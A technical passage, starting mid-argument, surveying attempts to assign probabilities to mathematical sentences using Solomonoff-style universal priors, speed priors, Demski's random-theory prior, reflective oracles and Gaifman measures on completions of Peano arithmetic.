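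Garrabrant agreed, but limited the complaint to cases where the real world has probability zero under the prior. Arithmetic is such a case for M. The proof in the previous section used only the sentences that PA decides, so it also shows that M gives probability zero to the full set of correct verdicts on them. Every hypothesis in M's mixture eventually fails, and a hypothesis may be ahead for now because of sentences unrelated to the one we care about.

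Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, had already worked out an example of this kind for an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction. Let f be a function with values 0 and 1 such that f(n) takes about 2^n steps to compute, and no faster method predicts it better than a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Define a sequence E as follows:

- E(2k) = f(2k).
- E(2k + 1) is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10^k) is 1, and 0 otherwise.

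A predictor has n² steps to predict the nth bit, which is too few to compute f(n). The right probability of a 1 is therefore 1/3 at even positions and 2 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9 at odd ones.

But the mixture gives the wrong probability at position 10^k. By then there is enough time to compute f(2k + 1), but not f(10^k). If f(2k + 1) is 0, the bits at positions 2k + 1 and 10^k are equal. The programs in the mixture print guesses, and they gain weight when all their guesses are correct. A program that guesses the two bits independently, with the right probabilities, has an 8/27 chance of getting both right. A program that repeats its earlier guess has a 14/27 chance, because its two guesses are right or wrong together. Programs that copy or reverse their earlier guesses therefore come to dominate the mixture, even though those guesses are no evidence about f(10^k). As a result, the mixture gives a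 1 at position 10^k a probability of 4/9 or 5/9 instead of 1/3.

### A program that fits every update

Wei Dai raised a different problem, which arises even if the prior learns to predict the updates. A program could search all PA proofs up to length 10^100 and then print the truth sequence, with 1 for each sentence it has proved, 0 for each one it has refuted, and the result of a coin toss for each of the others. The program is short, M doesn't penalise its running time, and its output agrees with every update anyone will ever make.

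Suppose describing this program takes 1,000 bits more than describing a fair coin. Each update halves the weight of the coin hypothesis, so the two have equal weight after 1,000 updates, and the program has 2^100 times as much after 1,100. Wei Dai expected the posterior to consist almost entirely of this program and variations with other length limits.

These programs give "91 is composite" a probability of one, but they handle the other two statements badly. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so the programs toss one coin for the statement that PA is consistent and another for its negation. Each statement gets a probability of 0.5, and the programs count both as true a quarter of the time.

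For the digit of π, a program whose limit is too low tosses a separate coin for each of the ten possible values. Each value therefore gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the chance that exactly one counts as true is 10/1024, or about 1%. A program with a limit of 10^200 would find the answer, and 10^200 is about as easy to describe as 10^100. If such programs had 40% of the weight and the rest tossed coins, the prior would give a 7 a probability of 0.7 if the digit is 7 and 0.3 if it isn't, but nobody could tell which.

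Updating on more theorems won't help, because we can only update on sentences with proofs short enough for us to find. These updates can't raise a program's weight for giving sensible probabilities to the rest. If a program decides the remaining sentences by coin toss, we could replace the tosses with zeros and it would fit the proved theorems just as well, while counting both the consistency of PA and its negation as false.

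Wei Dai also considered updating on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead of on proofs, but after a while the prior might just pick out that particular person from the space of all programs.

### Penalising slow programs

cousin_it accepted that the posterior would consist mostly of slow programs, and suggested that if the approach worked at all, one could replace the universal prior with a speed prior. Charlie Steiner replied that judging programs by speed alone would favour a *lookup table*, a program that simply stores the answers. A table of the first N answers takes about N bits and perhaps N steps. The shortest general program needs only about log N bits, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. If we add a penalty for length to a penalty for time, the table eventually wins unless the first grows very quickly or the second very slowly. It then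 tells us nothing about sentences that aren't in it.

The speed prior's time penalty grows slowly, as cousin_it pointed out. In the variant that Filan and colleagues propose, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Steiner agreed that this might favour programs that are neither tables nor brute-force searches.

A rough calculation suggests that brute-force search can take fewer bits than the table in cousin_it's procedure, where the updates arrive in order of proof length. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are 16^100 = 2^400 possible proofs of 100 symbols. The running time needed to search them counts for about 400 bits, and the program itself for perhaps 500. Storing 1,000 unrelated verdicts takes 1,000 bits. As the proofs get longer, the number of verdicts grows exponentially, while the search needs only four more bits per symbol.

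Those four bits also penalise searching further than the updates require, so most of the weight goes to programs that search just far enough to fit the known theorems and then decide the rest by coin toss. The speed prior therefore avoids the lookup table but still has Wei Dai's problem, because the digit of π again gets a probability of 0.5.

### Letting programs print the bits in any order

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski 2012) described the same encoding six years before cousin_it's post and rejected it for two reasons. First, M's definition doesn't include the fact that the bits represent sentences, so after we accept a sentence, M still gives some probability to its negation, as the toy machine did. Second, M's programs must print their bits in order, but a program can generally list the consequences of a set of axioms only in the order it finds the proofs. If sentence 40 has a very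 long proof and sentence 41 a short one, a program that prints in order must settle 40 first, and if 40 is undecidable, it may search forever.

To separate the second problem from the first, Demski considers programs that print pairs consisting of a location and a bit. The pair (40, 1) sets the 40th bit to 1, and the pairs can come in any order. A program might later print (40, 0), which contradicts the earlier pair, and his three priors differ in how they handle such contradictions.

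| Prior | Effect of printing (40, 1) and later (40, 0) | Can a program approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| M′₁: the earliest pair counts | Bit 40 stays 1 | Yes, from below |
| M′₂: a contradiction disqualifies the program | The program no longer counts at any location | Yes, but estimates can fall as well as rise |
| M′₃: the latest pair counts | Bit 40 becomes 0, and may change again | No |

For M′₁, we add a program's weight when it first sets a bit and never have to remove it, but for M′₂ we may have to remove it later. Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, a mailing-list post about a similar prior on logical theories, explains why the estimates still converge. A theory can "self-destruct" only once, so its weight is added at most once and removed at most once. After some finite time, the N shortest theories have all reached their final states, and the possible error from the longer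 ones shrinks as N grows.

Under M′₃, a program can change a bit any number of times, but it contributes nothing to that bit if it never stops changing it. A program that flips bit 40 whenever it finds another 7 in π would contribute to that bit only if π contains finitely many 7s. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) studies machines that can revise their output, and includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no limit-computable weighting of finite strings dominates all the others.

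Suppose P were such a weighting. We divide the strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in the nth block. In each block, we pick the string with the smallest weight under P and give it n times that weight. The new weighting Q has no greater total than P, and it is limit-computable because the estimates of P eventually settle enough to fix each choice. But Q exceeds P by a factor of about n on the string picked from the nth block, so P doesn't dominate Q. Programs that can revise their output can imitate every limit-computable weighting, so M′₃ dominates all such weightings and can't be limit-computable.

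Demski shows that each prior on the list M, M′₁, M′₂, M′₃ dominates the one before it. For example, M′₂ can imitate a program from M′₁ by suppressing every pair for a location that already has a bit. He conjectures that none of the earlier priors dominates a later one. But if we compare M and M′₁ only on complete beginnings of the sequence, M also dominates M′₁, because M′₁ is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M′₁ has an advantage on scattered bits, which are what cousin_it's procedure supplies.

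This is because one program searches PA proofs forever, printing (N, 1) when it proves sentence N and (N, 0) when it refutes it. If PA is consistent, this program agrees with every update, so the M′₁ probability of all the verdicts so far never falls below 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. If we keep only programs that print each verdict we update on, then by the product argument from the first section, the next verdict gets a probability of one half or less at most L times. The probability that all future verdicts will be correct approaches one. This is close to what cousin_it hoped for, and M can't achieve it because M gives the full set of correct verdicts probability zero.

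But the program determines each verdict by finding its proof. An approximation of M′₁ from below includes the program's weight for the digit of π only after the search reaches that digit, and the program never prints anything about the consistency of PA.

We could instead keep programs that haven't yet printed a verdict, because they haven't been wrong. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this rule can prevent learning, using a related prior in which programs list sentences. Suppose the sentences describe the flips of a coin that lands on "true" 30% of the time. A program that predicts every flip with the right probabilities loses about 0.88 bits of weight per flip, or 881 bits after 1,000 flips. A program that prints nothing until the 1,000th flip loses only the few bits needed to specify the number 1,000. Untested programs making their first prediction therefore outweigh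 programs with a long record. The argument is only a sketch, because it doesn't rule out that programs which predict some of the flips could fix this problem.

None of Demski's three priors addresses his first objection, because a program can still set the bits for both a sentence and its negation to 1 without printing two pairs for the same location. He therefore regards them as priors for predicting sequences, not as probabilities for logical theories.

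## Predicting answers to mathematical questions

With a truth sequence, the prior must predict every bit, including truth values that no computable rule can compute. We can avoid this by including the questions in the data and scoring only the prior's predictions of the answers. For example, the sequence might contain the number 91 followed by 1 for "composite", then 97 followed by 0 for "prime". The questions can come from any source, and the prior needs no change.

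### Solomonoff's version

Solomonoff called this problem *operator induction*. We have some question-and-answer pairs and a new question, and we want a probability for each possible answer. Each question might describe a mushroom, and each answer might be "edible" or "poisonous".

One of Solomonoff's two solutions treats each question-answer pair as a single string, predicts complete pairs, and then compares the pairs that contain the new question. This also exploits regularities in the choice of questions, which is more work than the task requires. His other solution combines rules for answering questions, each with a starting weight of about 2^(−l), where l is the length of the rule's shortest description. We change the weights only when an answer arrives, multiplying each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to that answer.

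Suppose we ask which numbers are composite and consider only three rules: "toss a coin", "composite means even" and "try every possible divisor", with starting weights in the ratio 32 : 16 : 1. After correct answers for 8, 7, 12 and 13, the ratio is 2 : 16 : 1, because the coin's weight has halved four times. The mixture then gives "91 is composite" a probability of (1 + 1)/19, or about 0.11. That correct answer reduces the weight of the even-number rule to zero, so the ratio becomes 1 : 0 : 1. The mixture gives the next correct answer a probability of 0.75.

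Solomonoff proves that if a rule with a k-bit description generates the answers, the expected total of the squared errors is less than k ln 2. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about 69, however many questions are asked. The bound holds even if the questions switch from algebra to linguistics once the errors are small, because a rule that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so k is larger and the bound allows for new errors. Solomonoff admits that the result may still seem unreasonable at first, since the errors will surely grow after the switch.

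Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a sharper bound for rules that give definite yes-or-no answers. They use a prior that assigns probabilities only to answers and dominates every other lower semicomputable weighting of this kind. Under this *answers-only prior*, the probabilities of not getting the correct answer add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, for any choice of questions. The proof uses the product argument from the first section. The probabilities of the correct answers multiply to at least a constant times 2^(−k), and when a correct answer has probability a, the error 1 − a is at most ln(1/a).

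### Using the ordinary prior

The answers-only prior requires someone to decide in advance which bits are answers. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the ordinary prior could find the pattern without this help. The convergence theorem doesn't answer this, because it assumes that a computable source generates the whole sequence, including the questions. Even with such a source, the theorem's error bound includes the bits needed to describe how the questions arise. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex. The distribution of questions that mathematicians ask could also be very complex.

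Let f be a rule that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains, and suppose that a program which always finishes computes f. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if f makes infinitely many predictions on a particular sequence and all of them are correct, then M_norm's probability for the correct bit tends to one at the positions where f predicts. This holds whatever the other bits are, even if they form an uncomputable sequence.

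The proof compares M with a similar weighting m, where m(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed coin flips prints exactly x and then halts. Let x be the true sequence up to and including some answer, and let x′ be the same string with the last bit wrong.

1. Take all the inputs that make the universal machine print something beginning with x′. A program can compare each output with f and cut it off at the first disagreement. For these inputs, the cut comes exactly at the end of x′, because f was right about everything earlier.
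2. Each of these inputs now prints x′ and halts. So M(x′) is at most a constant times m(x′).
3. A program can flip the last bit of a string, so m(x′) is at most a constant times m(x).
4. M_norm gives the wrong answer a probability of M(x′)/(M(x) + M(x′)), which is therefore at most a constant times m(x)/M(x). This ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

The sequence 000… illustrates the last step. The probability M gives to a string of n zeros stays at or above some positive constant as n grows. But a program that prints exactly n zeros has to specify n, so the probability m gives to the string falls towards zero. For sequences in general, the 2011 paper relied on an unpublished proof by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since published a stronger result, that if m(x)/M(x) is raised to any fixed power greater than one, its sum over the prefixes x of any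 infinite sequence is finite.

### Why M can fail without normalisation

Lattimore and colleagues also show that unnormalised M can fail to learn the rule "each even bit repeats the bit before". They construct a sequence that obeys this rule, but M's probability for the correct even bit doesn't tend to one.

The construction begins with a string z that M gives almost no chance of continuing. To find z for a given number n, a procedure starts with the empty string and approximates M from below until one of the two possible next bits gives a string of weight above 2^(−n). It then extends the string with the other bit and repeats. Each step excludes a weight of more than 2^(−n), so there are at most 2^n steps. When the procedure stops, the two one-bit continuations of z have a total weight of at most 2 · 2^(−n). But z has a weight of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because a program can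 print it given only n. For n = 30, leaving constants aside, the weights are about 2^(−29) for the continuations and 2^(−10) for z, so M gives another bit a chance of only about one in 500,000.

Joining many such strings, with n growing fast enough to outweigh everything earlier, gives an infinite sequence on which M repeatedly assigns high probability to the output stopping. The last step is to write every bit twice. Each program that printed the original sequence up to some bit and stopped has a counterpart that prints the doubled sequence and stops between the two copies of that bit. At infinitely many even positions, M therefore assigns at least a fixed fraction of its probability to the output stopping just before the answer.

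The missing probability is assigned to there being no answer, just as the toy machine gave 0.8 to nothing following 01. M's probability for the correct bit also stays above a positive constant on this sequence. Normalising removes the problem. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure also depends on which version of M we choose. They allow any weighting that dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and expect some to fail and others not to.

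### Four kinds of question

The simplest mathematical example is a list of numbers, each followed by 1 if it is composite and 0 if it isn't. To show where each number ends, we can write a 1 before each of its binary digits and a 0 after the last. The number 91 is 1011011 in binary, so it becomes 111011111011110, followed by the answer, 1. A program can find each answer by trying every possible divisor, and it always finishes, so M_norm's probability for the correct answer tends to one for any infinite list of numbers. M_norm can also predict correctly with a different rule that fits the list, such as "always composite" if every number is even and greater than 2.

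Lattimore and colleagues use halting programs as questions, each followed by the first bit of its output. The natural rule is to run the program and see what it prints, but this never finishes on strings that contain a program that runs forever. They therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which f only has to finish on the beginnings of the actual sequence. The proof cuts an output only after confirming that f finishes at every earlier point.

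One such program could compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π and print 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise. If the stream contains this question for every digit in turn, M_norm learns to predict the correct answers, just as it learns to predict the output of a reliable calculator that prints the digits.

The second version of the theorem also covers sentences of arithmetic, provided that PA decides every sentence in the stream. The rule searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of the sentence or its negation. If PA is consistent, M_norm's probability for the correct verdict tends to one. This is compatible with the result that M gives probability zero to the full set of correct verdicts, because the questions now carry some of the information. No program can decide which sentences PA decides, so a list of exactly these sentences in numerical order is already an uncomputable sequence.

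Finally, we can take a truth sequence in which each sentence is followed by its negation. The rule predicts only the even bits, each as the opposite of the bit before. It always finishes, and it is correct even when the sequence lists all the truths of arithmetic. Therefore, given a sentence's bit, the probability M_norm assigns to the opposite bit for its negation approaches 1. If "PA is consistent" appears late enough and its bit is 1, M_norm assigns a probability near zero to its negation also having bit 1. But the theorem guarantees nothing about the first bit of each pair.

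### How large the errors can be

The 2011 theorem shows that the errors tend to zero but gives no rate. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error might be at most a constant times the length of the rule's description. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result from the previous section rules this out, because the total can be infinite even for the rule "always answer 0". For some streams, the total error after N questions exceeds a constant times log N/log log N for infinitely many N.

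The proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who can raise weights but never lower them. Alice places a total weight of at most 1 on question histories. Her weight on a history represents programs that print those questions and then a wrong answer. Bob also has a total weight of 1 to divide among the histories, but his weight on a history also counts towards all its beginnings. The probability of a wrong answer at a history is Alice's weight there divided by Bob's. Bob tries to keep the sum of these probabilities at 1 or less along every sequence of questions.

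Alice begins by putting 1/4 on the history 0 and 1/4 on the history 00. Bob now has two options:

- He can put more than 1/2 on 0. Less than 1/2 is then left for the history 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there and the ratio exceeds 1.
- He can put at most 1/2 on 0. The sum of the two ratios is then at most 1 only if he puts exactly 1/2 on both 0 and 00. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on the history 01. Bob can never put more than 1/2 there, so the sum along this history is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

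Bob could keep the sum at 1 if he knew all of Alice's moves in advance. M has the same limitation as Bob, because approximating it from below means adding weight to histories before finding all the programs that give wrong answers. Alice can repeat larger versions of the same strategy to make the sum as large as she likes.

The squared errors always have a finite sum, but the bounds for M_norm are enormous. For a rule with a 100-bit program, the formulas give:

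| Prior | Rules | Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_norm | Any that always finish | Total squared error | 10^68 |
| M_norm | Yes-or-no rules within a fixed time limit | Total squared error | 2 × 10^9 |
| Answers-only | Any yes-or-no rule | Total error | 69 |

The figures for M_norm leave out an unknown constant factor, which for yes-or-no rules depends on the time limit. The figure for the answers-only prior leaves out an unknown additive constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the general bound has to grow exponentially with the length of the rule, as theirs does.

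We can't use these bounds to decide how far to trust a particular answer, because a finite total error can still include a large error on the one question we care about. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of universal machine, but such a choice can ruin any number of early predictions. We also can't compute M_norm's probabilities to a known accuracy, and Garrabrant's example in the previous section shows that a time-limited approximation can settle on the wrong probabilities.

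### Models that leave part of the data open

Kosoy's method for partial patterns also applies to questions and answers. It represents each pattern by an *incomplete model*, which is a convex set of measures, meaning that any mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set. Besides fixing certain bits, such a model can require the next observation, which may be 0, 1, 2 or 3, to be odd. Another model might require only that each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 0.1, as when a noisy sensor outputs a random reading 30% of the time.

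Kosoy's forecaster works like a betting market. Each incomplete model on a countable list has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is correct. The forecaster sets its probabilities, which act as prices, so that all the gamblers together make no profit. This limits how much any one gambler can win. If the forecasts kept violating a correct model, its gamblers could win without limit, so with probability one the forecasts converge to every correct model on the list. The method adapts the one in *Logical Induction*.

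These forecasts can also cover bits further ahead. If each even bit repeats the bit before, then for any fixed k, the forecaster's probability that the two bits of the kth pair from now will match tends to one, even before either bit arrives. The 2011 theorem guarantees this kind of accuracy only once the first bit of a pair is known. If each pair instead represented a sentence and its negation, the two bits would always differ, and the probabilities of the two sentences in the next pair would add up to nearly one before anyone had settled either sentence.

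Kosoy gives no bound on the errors and doesn't analyse the computing time. The forecaster is also a new construction, so its guarantees don't apply to M_norm.

### Letting hypotheses use the predictor

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves similar results for a closer relative of Solomonoff's prior. Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar mentored the project.

We can't assume that the natural proof of an error bound works for M. That proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which follows the rule wherever the rule gives an answer and otherwise makes the same predictions as the original. If the copy were one of the predictor's hypotheses, dominance would limit how much better it could do. But M's hypotheses are lower semicomputable and its predictions are not, so the copy may not be one of those hypotheses. A halting oracle doesn't help, because machines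 with that oracle can't compute their own universal prior, M^H.

A *reflective oracle*, introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), avoids this problem by answering some questions at random. A machine can ask the oracle whether a particular machine, given a certain history, prints a 1 with probability greater than p. The machine being asked about may use the same oracle. If that machine always prints a bit, the oracle answers yes when the machine's probability of printing a 1 is above p and no when it is below p. When the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

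Letting the oracle answer randomly when a probability is exactly 1/2 avoids a contradiction. A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print a 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always says yes, the machine never prints a 1, and if the oracle always says no, the machine always prints a 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the machine prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

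A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such oracles exist. The proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) starts with all possible assignments of probabilities to the oracle's answers and the machines' outputs. It maps each assignment to the set of assignments that are correct responses to it. An assignment that belongs to its own set gives a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

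The oracle also assigns the probability that a machine runs forever to the outputs 0 and 1. If a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle gives 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every machine therefore defines a true measure. One of these measures, ξ, dominates all the others, and a machine with the oracle can compute ξ's predictions.

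The corrected copy ν is one of the hypotheses that ξ dominates. When the rule abstains, ν and ξ make the same prediction, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. When the rule gives an answer, ν assigns it probability one. If the rule is always correct, the product of ξ's probabilities for the rule's answers is therefore at least 2^(−(K + C)), where K is the length of the rule's description in bits and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.36, or about 2^(−1.5), so they account for about 1.5 of the K + C bits.

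The errors on all the answers therefore add up to at most (K + C) ln 2. Lattimore and colleagues hoped to prove this kind of bound for M_norm, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that M_norm has no such bound.

### Rules that give probabilities

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability of a 1. The comparison hypothesis uses ξ's prediction if it is within the limits and the nearer limit if it is not. For any source whose probability of a 1 stays within these limits, the expected sum of the squared distances from ξ's predictions to the range between them is at most ½(K + C) ln 2. If K + C is 100, the expected number of predictions that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

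When the two limits are equal, the rule specifies an exact probability. Suppose a calculator's answers are independently wrong 1% of the time, and we record them instead of the correct answers. The rule that the calculator gives the true answer with probability 0.99 is computable, however we choose the questions. ξ's predictions converge to this rule's probabilities with probability one.

But we can't use this theorem to keep the probability of each digit of π at 0.1. The rule "each digit is 7 with probability 0.1" is easy to compute, but the theorem doesn't apply because the digits of π come from a source that breaks this rule by giving every correct digit probability one. The program that computes the digits is also a rule, and ξ converges to it.

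In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues asked whether M_norm learns rules that give probabilities. Kusum answers this question for ξ but leaves it open for M_norm.

A similar argument shows that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, including the truths of arithmetic. For example, if ξ makes infinitely many predictions well inside the range from 0.6 to 0.7, the proportion of 1s among the outcomes of its predictions in that range eventually comes arbitrarily close to the range. (The exact statement gives less weight to predictions near the ends.) If 1s kept occurring more often than predicted, a hypothesis that slightly raised each of these predictions would outperform ξ by an unbounded amount, which dominance rules out. Logical inductors, discussed in a later section, have related properties. Calibration is a weak requirement, though, since always predicting 0.5 satisfies it on a sequence with equally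 many 0s and 1s.

Kusum extends the main theorem to events about the next m bits. For a truth sequence in which each sentence is followed by its negation, we can take m = 2. Before either bit of a new pair arrives, ξ's probability that they will differ tends to one, as it does for Kosoy's forecaster.

The completions of PA have probability zero under M, but a reflective oracle makes it possible to give them positive probability. Consider a machine that receives the beginning of a truth sequence and searches for a proof that one of the two possible next bits contradicts PA or the earlier bits. If it finds one, it prints the other bit. If both bits are acceptable, it runs forever, and the oracle determines the probability of each. If PA is consistent, the resulting measure always extends a string consistent with PA to another such string, so it produces a completion of PA with probability one.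 Because ξ dominates this measure, ξ also gives the completions positive probability, and we can condition on them.

As with M^H, this conditioning settles every sentence that PA decides and, if PA is sound, gives "PA is consistent" a probability strictly between zero and one. The exact value depends on the oracle and on the weights of the hypotheses, so it doesn't measure the evidence for consistency.

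### Questions without a computable rule

If a stream of questions covers every sentence of arithmetic in turn, searching for proofs is no longer a rule of the required kind, because the search never finishes on an undecidable sentence. Lattimore and colleagues consider a similar rule for a sequence that records which programs halt. The rule runs each program and predicts a 1 if it halts. If the program never halts, the rule runs forever too, and neither predicts nor abstains. They suspect that their theorem fails for such rules, but leave the question open. The bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't cover such rules either.

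The theorems don't apply to the undecidable sentences, because no computable rule gives the correct verdict on every sentence. Being right about all earlier sentences therefore doesn't guarantee being right about "PA is consistent".

We can ask instead whether the first n proofs in PA include a proof of 0 = 1. A program can always answer this, and if PA is consistent, the answer is no for every n. M_norm's probability for a "yes" on the next question therefore tends to zero. But the consistency of PA is a claim about every n, and guarantees about one answer at a time don't give a probability for the whole claim. As the previous section explained, the chances of a future exception can have an infinite sum even though each is tiny.

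If we ask the questions in order and record only the answers, the data are a string of zeros. M's probability that the zeros will continue forever then tends to one. However, M would give the same probability for any other search that had found nothing so far. For example, a search for a natural number larger than 10^(10^100) eventually succeeds, but it produces the same zeros for as long as anyone could run it.

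## Putting the prior on theories instead of strings

The universal prior M gives the completions of PA probability zero because no machine fed with coin flips can keep printing their bits correctly. We can avoid this by giving probabilities to the completions without requiring a machine to print them.

### Choosing a completion at random

Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, laid the groundwork for this approach. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), he showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences comes from a measure on completions. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the completions that contain it.

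The drawback, as we saw in the second section, is that only sentences PA leaves undecided can have a probability between zero and one. Suppose we give a probability of 0.7 to one completion that contains "PA is consistent" and 0.3 to another that contains its negation. Then "PA is consistent" has probability 0.7, but "91 is composite" has probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 because both completions contain it.

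*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves both directions of the correspondence. A measure on completions always gives coherent probabilities, because each completion contains exactly one of A and its negation. Conversely, a coherent assignment gives a number to each set of completions that share a given sentence, and these numbers always extend to a measure. The extension could fail only if there were an infinite list of sentences that no completion contains in full, although every finite part of the list keeps a probability above some fixed positive number. But if no completion contains the whole list, then the list contradicts PA, and the proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of its sentences, which together already have probability zero.

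We saw earlier that no computable assignment of this kind exists, but a more direct proof doesn't use M. Suppose a program could compute the probabilities. We could then go through the sentences in order. For each one, we would compute with increasing accuracy the probability that it is true along with everything accepted so far, and the same probability for its negation. At least one of the two is positive, so we would eventually confirm that one of them is and accept the corresponding sentence. Continuing forever would print a completion of PA, which no program can do.

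We can't even approximate the probabilities from below. If we could, we would also be able to approximate the probability of A from above, by subtracting our approximation for "not A" from one. Having approximations from both sides would let us compute the probability of A. The best we can hope for is a limit-computable assignment. The mixture in the example is limit-computable if we build both completions sentence by sentence, as in the first section, starting one from PA plus the statement that PA is consistent and the other from PA plus the negation of that statement. But Gaifman's theorem allows a weight of 0.07 as well as 0.7, so we still need a way to choose the weights.

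### Building a theory from random sentences

Demski generates random sentences much as Solomonoff generates random programs. A random grammar writes each sentence symbol by symbol. To number a variable, for example, it repeatedly either adds one of the ten digits or stops, with each of these eleven options having probability 1/11. Every extra symbol makes a sentence less likely, so short sentences come up most often.

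The process draws one sentence after another, keeping each one that is consistent with everything kept so far and discarding the rest. This continues forever, and the prior probability of A is the probability that the process ever keeps A. Demski starts with an empty theory. For arithmetic, we can start with the axioms of PA, so that the process also discards any sentence that PA refutes.

If PA is consistent, the result is a completion of PA with probability one. While the process has kept neither A nor its negation, at least one of them is still consistent with the theory, so each draw has at least a fixed positive chance of settling A. The probability that A is never settled is therefore zero. The process can't keep both A and its negation, because they contradict each other.

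The prior therefore respects logic:

- If PA proves A, the process can never keep its negation, so it eventually keeps A, which has probability one.
- If A entails B, every theory that contains A also rejects "not B" and eventually includes B. So B is at least as probable as A, and equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Every theory that contains A contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B", so the probabilities of these two add up to the probability of A.

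Every sentence consistent with PA also has a positive probability, because the process might draw it first. If PA is sound, this applies to both "PA is consistent" and its negation. Their exact probabilities depend on their lengths in the chosen grammar and on the lengths of all the other sentences that imply one or the other.

### Estimating the prior by sampling

No program can run this process exactly, because it would have to know whether each new sentence is consistent with the others. To estimate the probability of A, Demski uses a search for contradictions with a time limit of t steps:

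1. Draw a sentence and add it to the theory.
2. Search the theory for a contradiction for t steps. If the search finds one, remove the sentence just added.
3. Repeat until the theory contains A or its negation, and record which it is.
4. Start again with a new theory and a slightly larger t.

The estimate is the proportion of rounds that ended with A. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so the chance of overlooking one falls towards zero as t grows, while the chance of drawing a consistent theory doesn't fall. The later rounds eventually outnumber the early, unreliable ones, so the estimate converges to the prior probability.

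The round could reject both A and "not A" forever if the theory contains a contradiction that takes slightly more than t steps to find, but adding either statement produces one that the search finds immediately. We can prevent this by designing the search so that whenever it can refute both the theory with A and the theory with "not A", it can refute the theory alone in the same time.

This makes the prior limit-computable, which means we can compute estimates that converge to it but never know how close an estimate is. Mercier and colleagues conclude from this that such a prior is as useless to us as one that can't be defined in arithmetic. That is fair if we only care about the limit. But someone could still use the estimates along the way, and only those estimates can express uncertainty about a theorem.

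### Temporary probabilities for theorems

Suppose the process can draw only three sentences: "the digit is 7" with probability 0.4, "the digit is 8" with probability 0.4, and the longer "the digit is neither 7 nor 8" with probability 0.2. If the digit is in fact 7, the estimates depend on what the search can refute in the time available.

| What the search can refute | "7" | "8" | "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
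| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of the sentences together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Also "8" on its own | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Also "neither" on its own | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the process accepts all three sentences, although they contradict one another. In the second, it keeps whichever it draws first and rejects the others. The last row gives the true values of the prior, but nobody can run the search long enough to reach it. In practice we would stay in the second row, where the digit has a temporary probability distribution even though PA determines it.

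This is closer to what we wanted than anything M provides, but the probabilities are not very sensible. "Neither" covers eight of the ten possible digits but gets only 0.2, because it is a longer sentence. Length also skews the probabilities if we use one sentence for each digit. In the basic notation of PA, the number 7 is 0 with "plus one" applied seven times. If each "plus one" halves the chance of drawing a sentence, and the process draws only these ten sentences, the digit 0 gets a temporary probability of about 0.5 and the digit 7 gets 4/1023, or about 0.004.

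Demski points out that when a proof is too long to find in the available time, the procedure treats the theorem exactly like an unprovable sentence. The theorem's probability then depends on how well the theorem fits the evidence, given the logical connections found so far. A general statement would tend to become more probable as we confirm more of its instances, even if it has a proof we haven't found. Demski adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about the procedure.

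In the comments on *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a LessWrong post about a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, someone asked how the prior would work for the last digit of the trillionth prime. Demski answered that a search too short to find the digit would still give a reasonable distribution over the possible values. The distribution would obey every law available to the search and favour simple theories.

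The commenter objected that building and checking many theories might take more work than proving the sentence. If 700 of 1,000 theories contain A, the procedure has in a sense proved A 700 times. Demski replied that random sampling is only one way to calculate the prior, and that a clever program could save much of the work by exploring the possible theories systematically. The commenter also objected that a sampled theory might not mention the sentence we care about until we add it at the end. Even if the search had ruled out 0 as the last digit, "the last digit is 3" might then get a probability of 0.5, because neither it nor its negation produced a contradiction in time.

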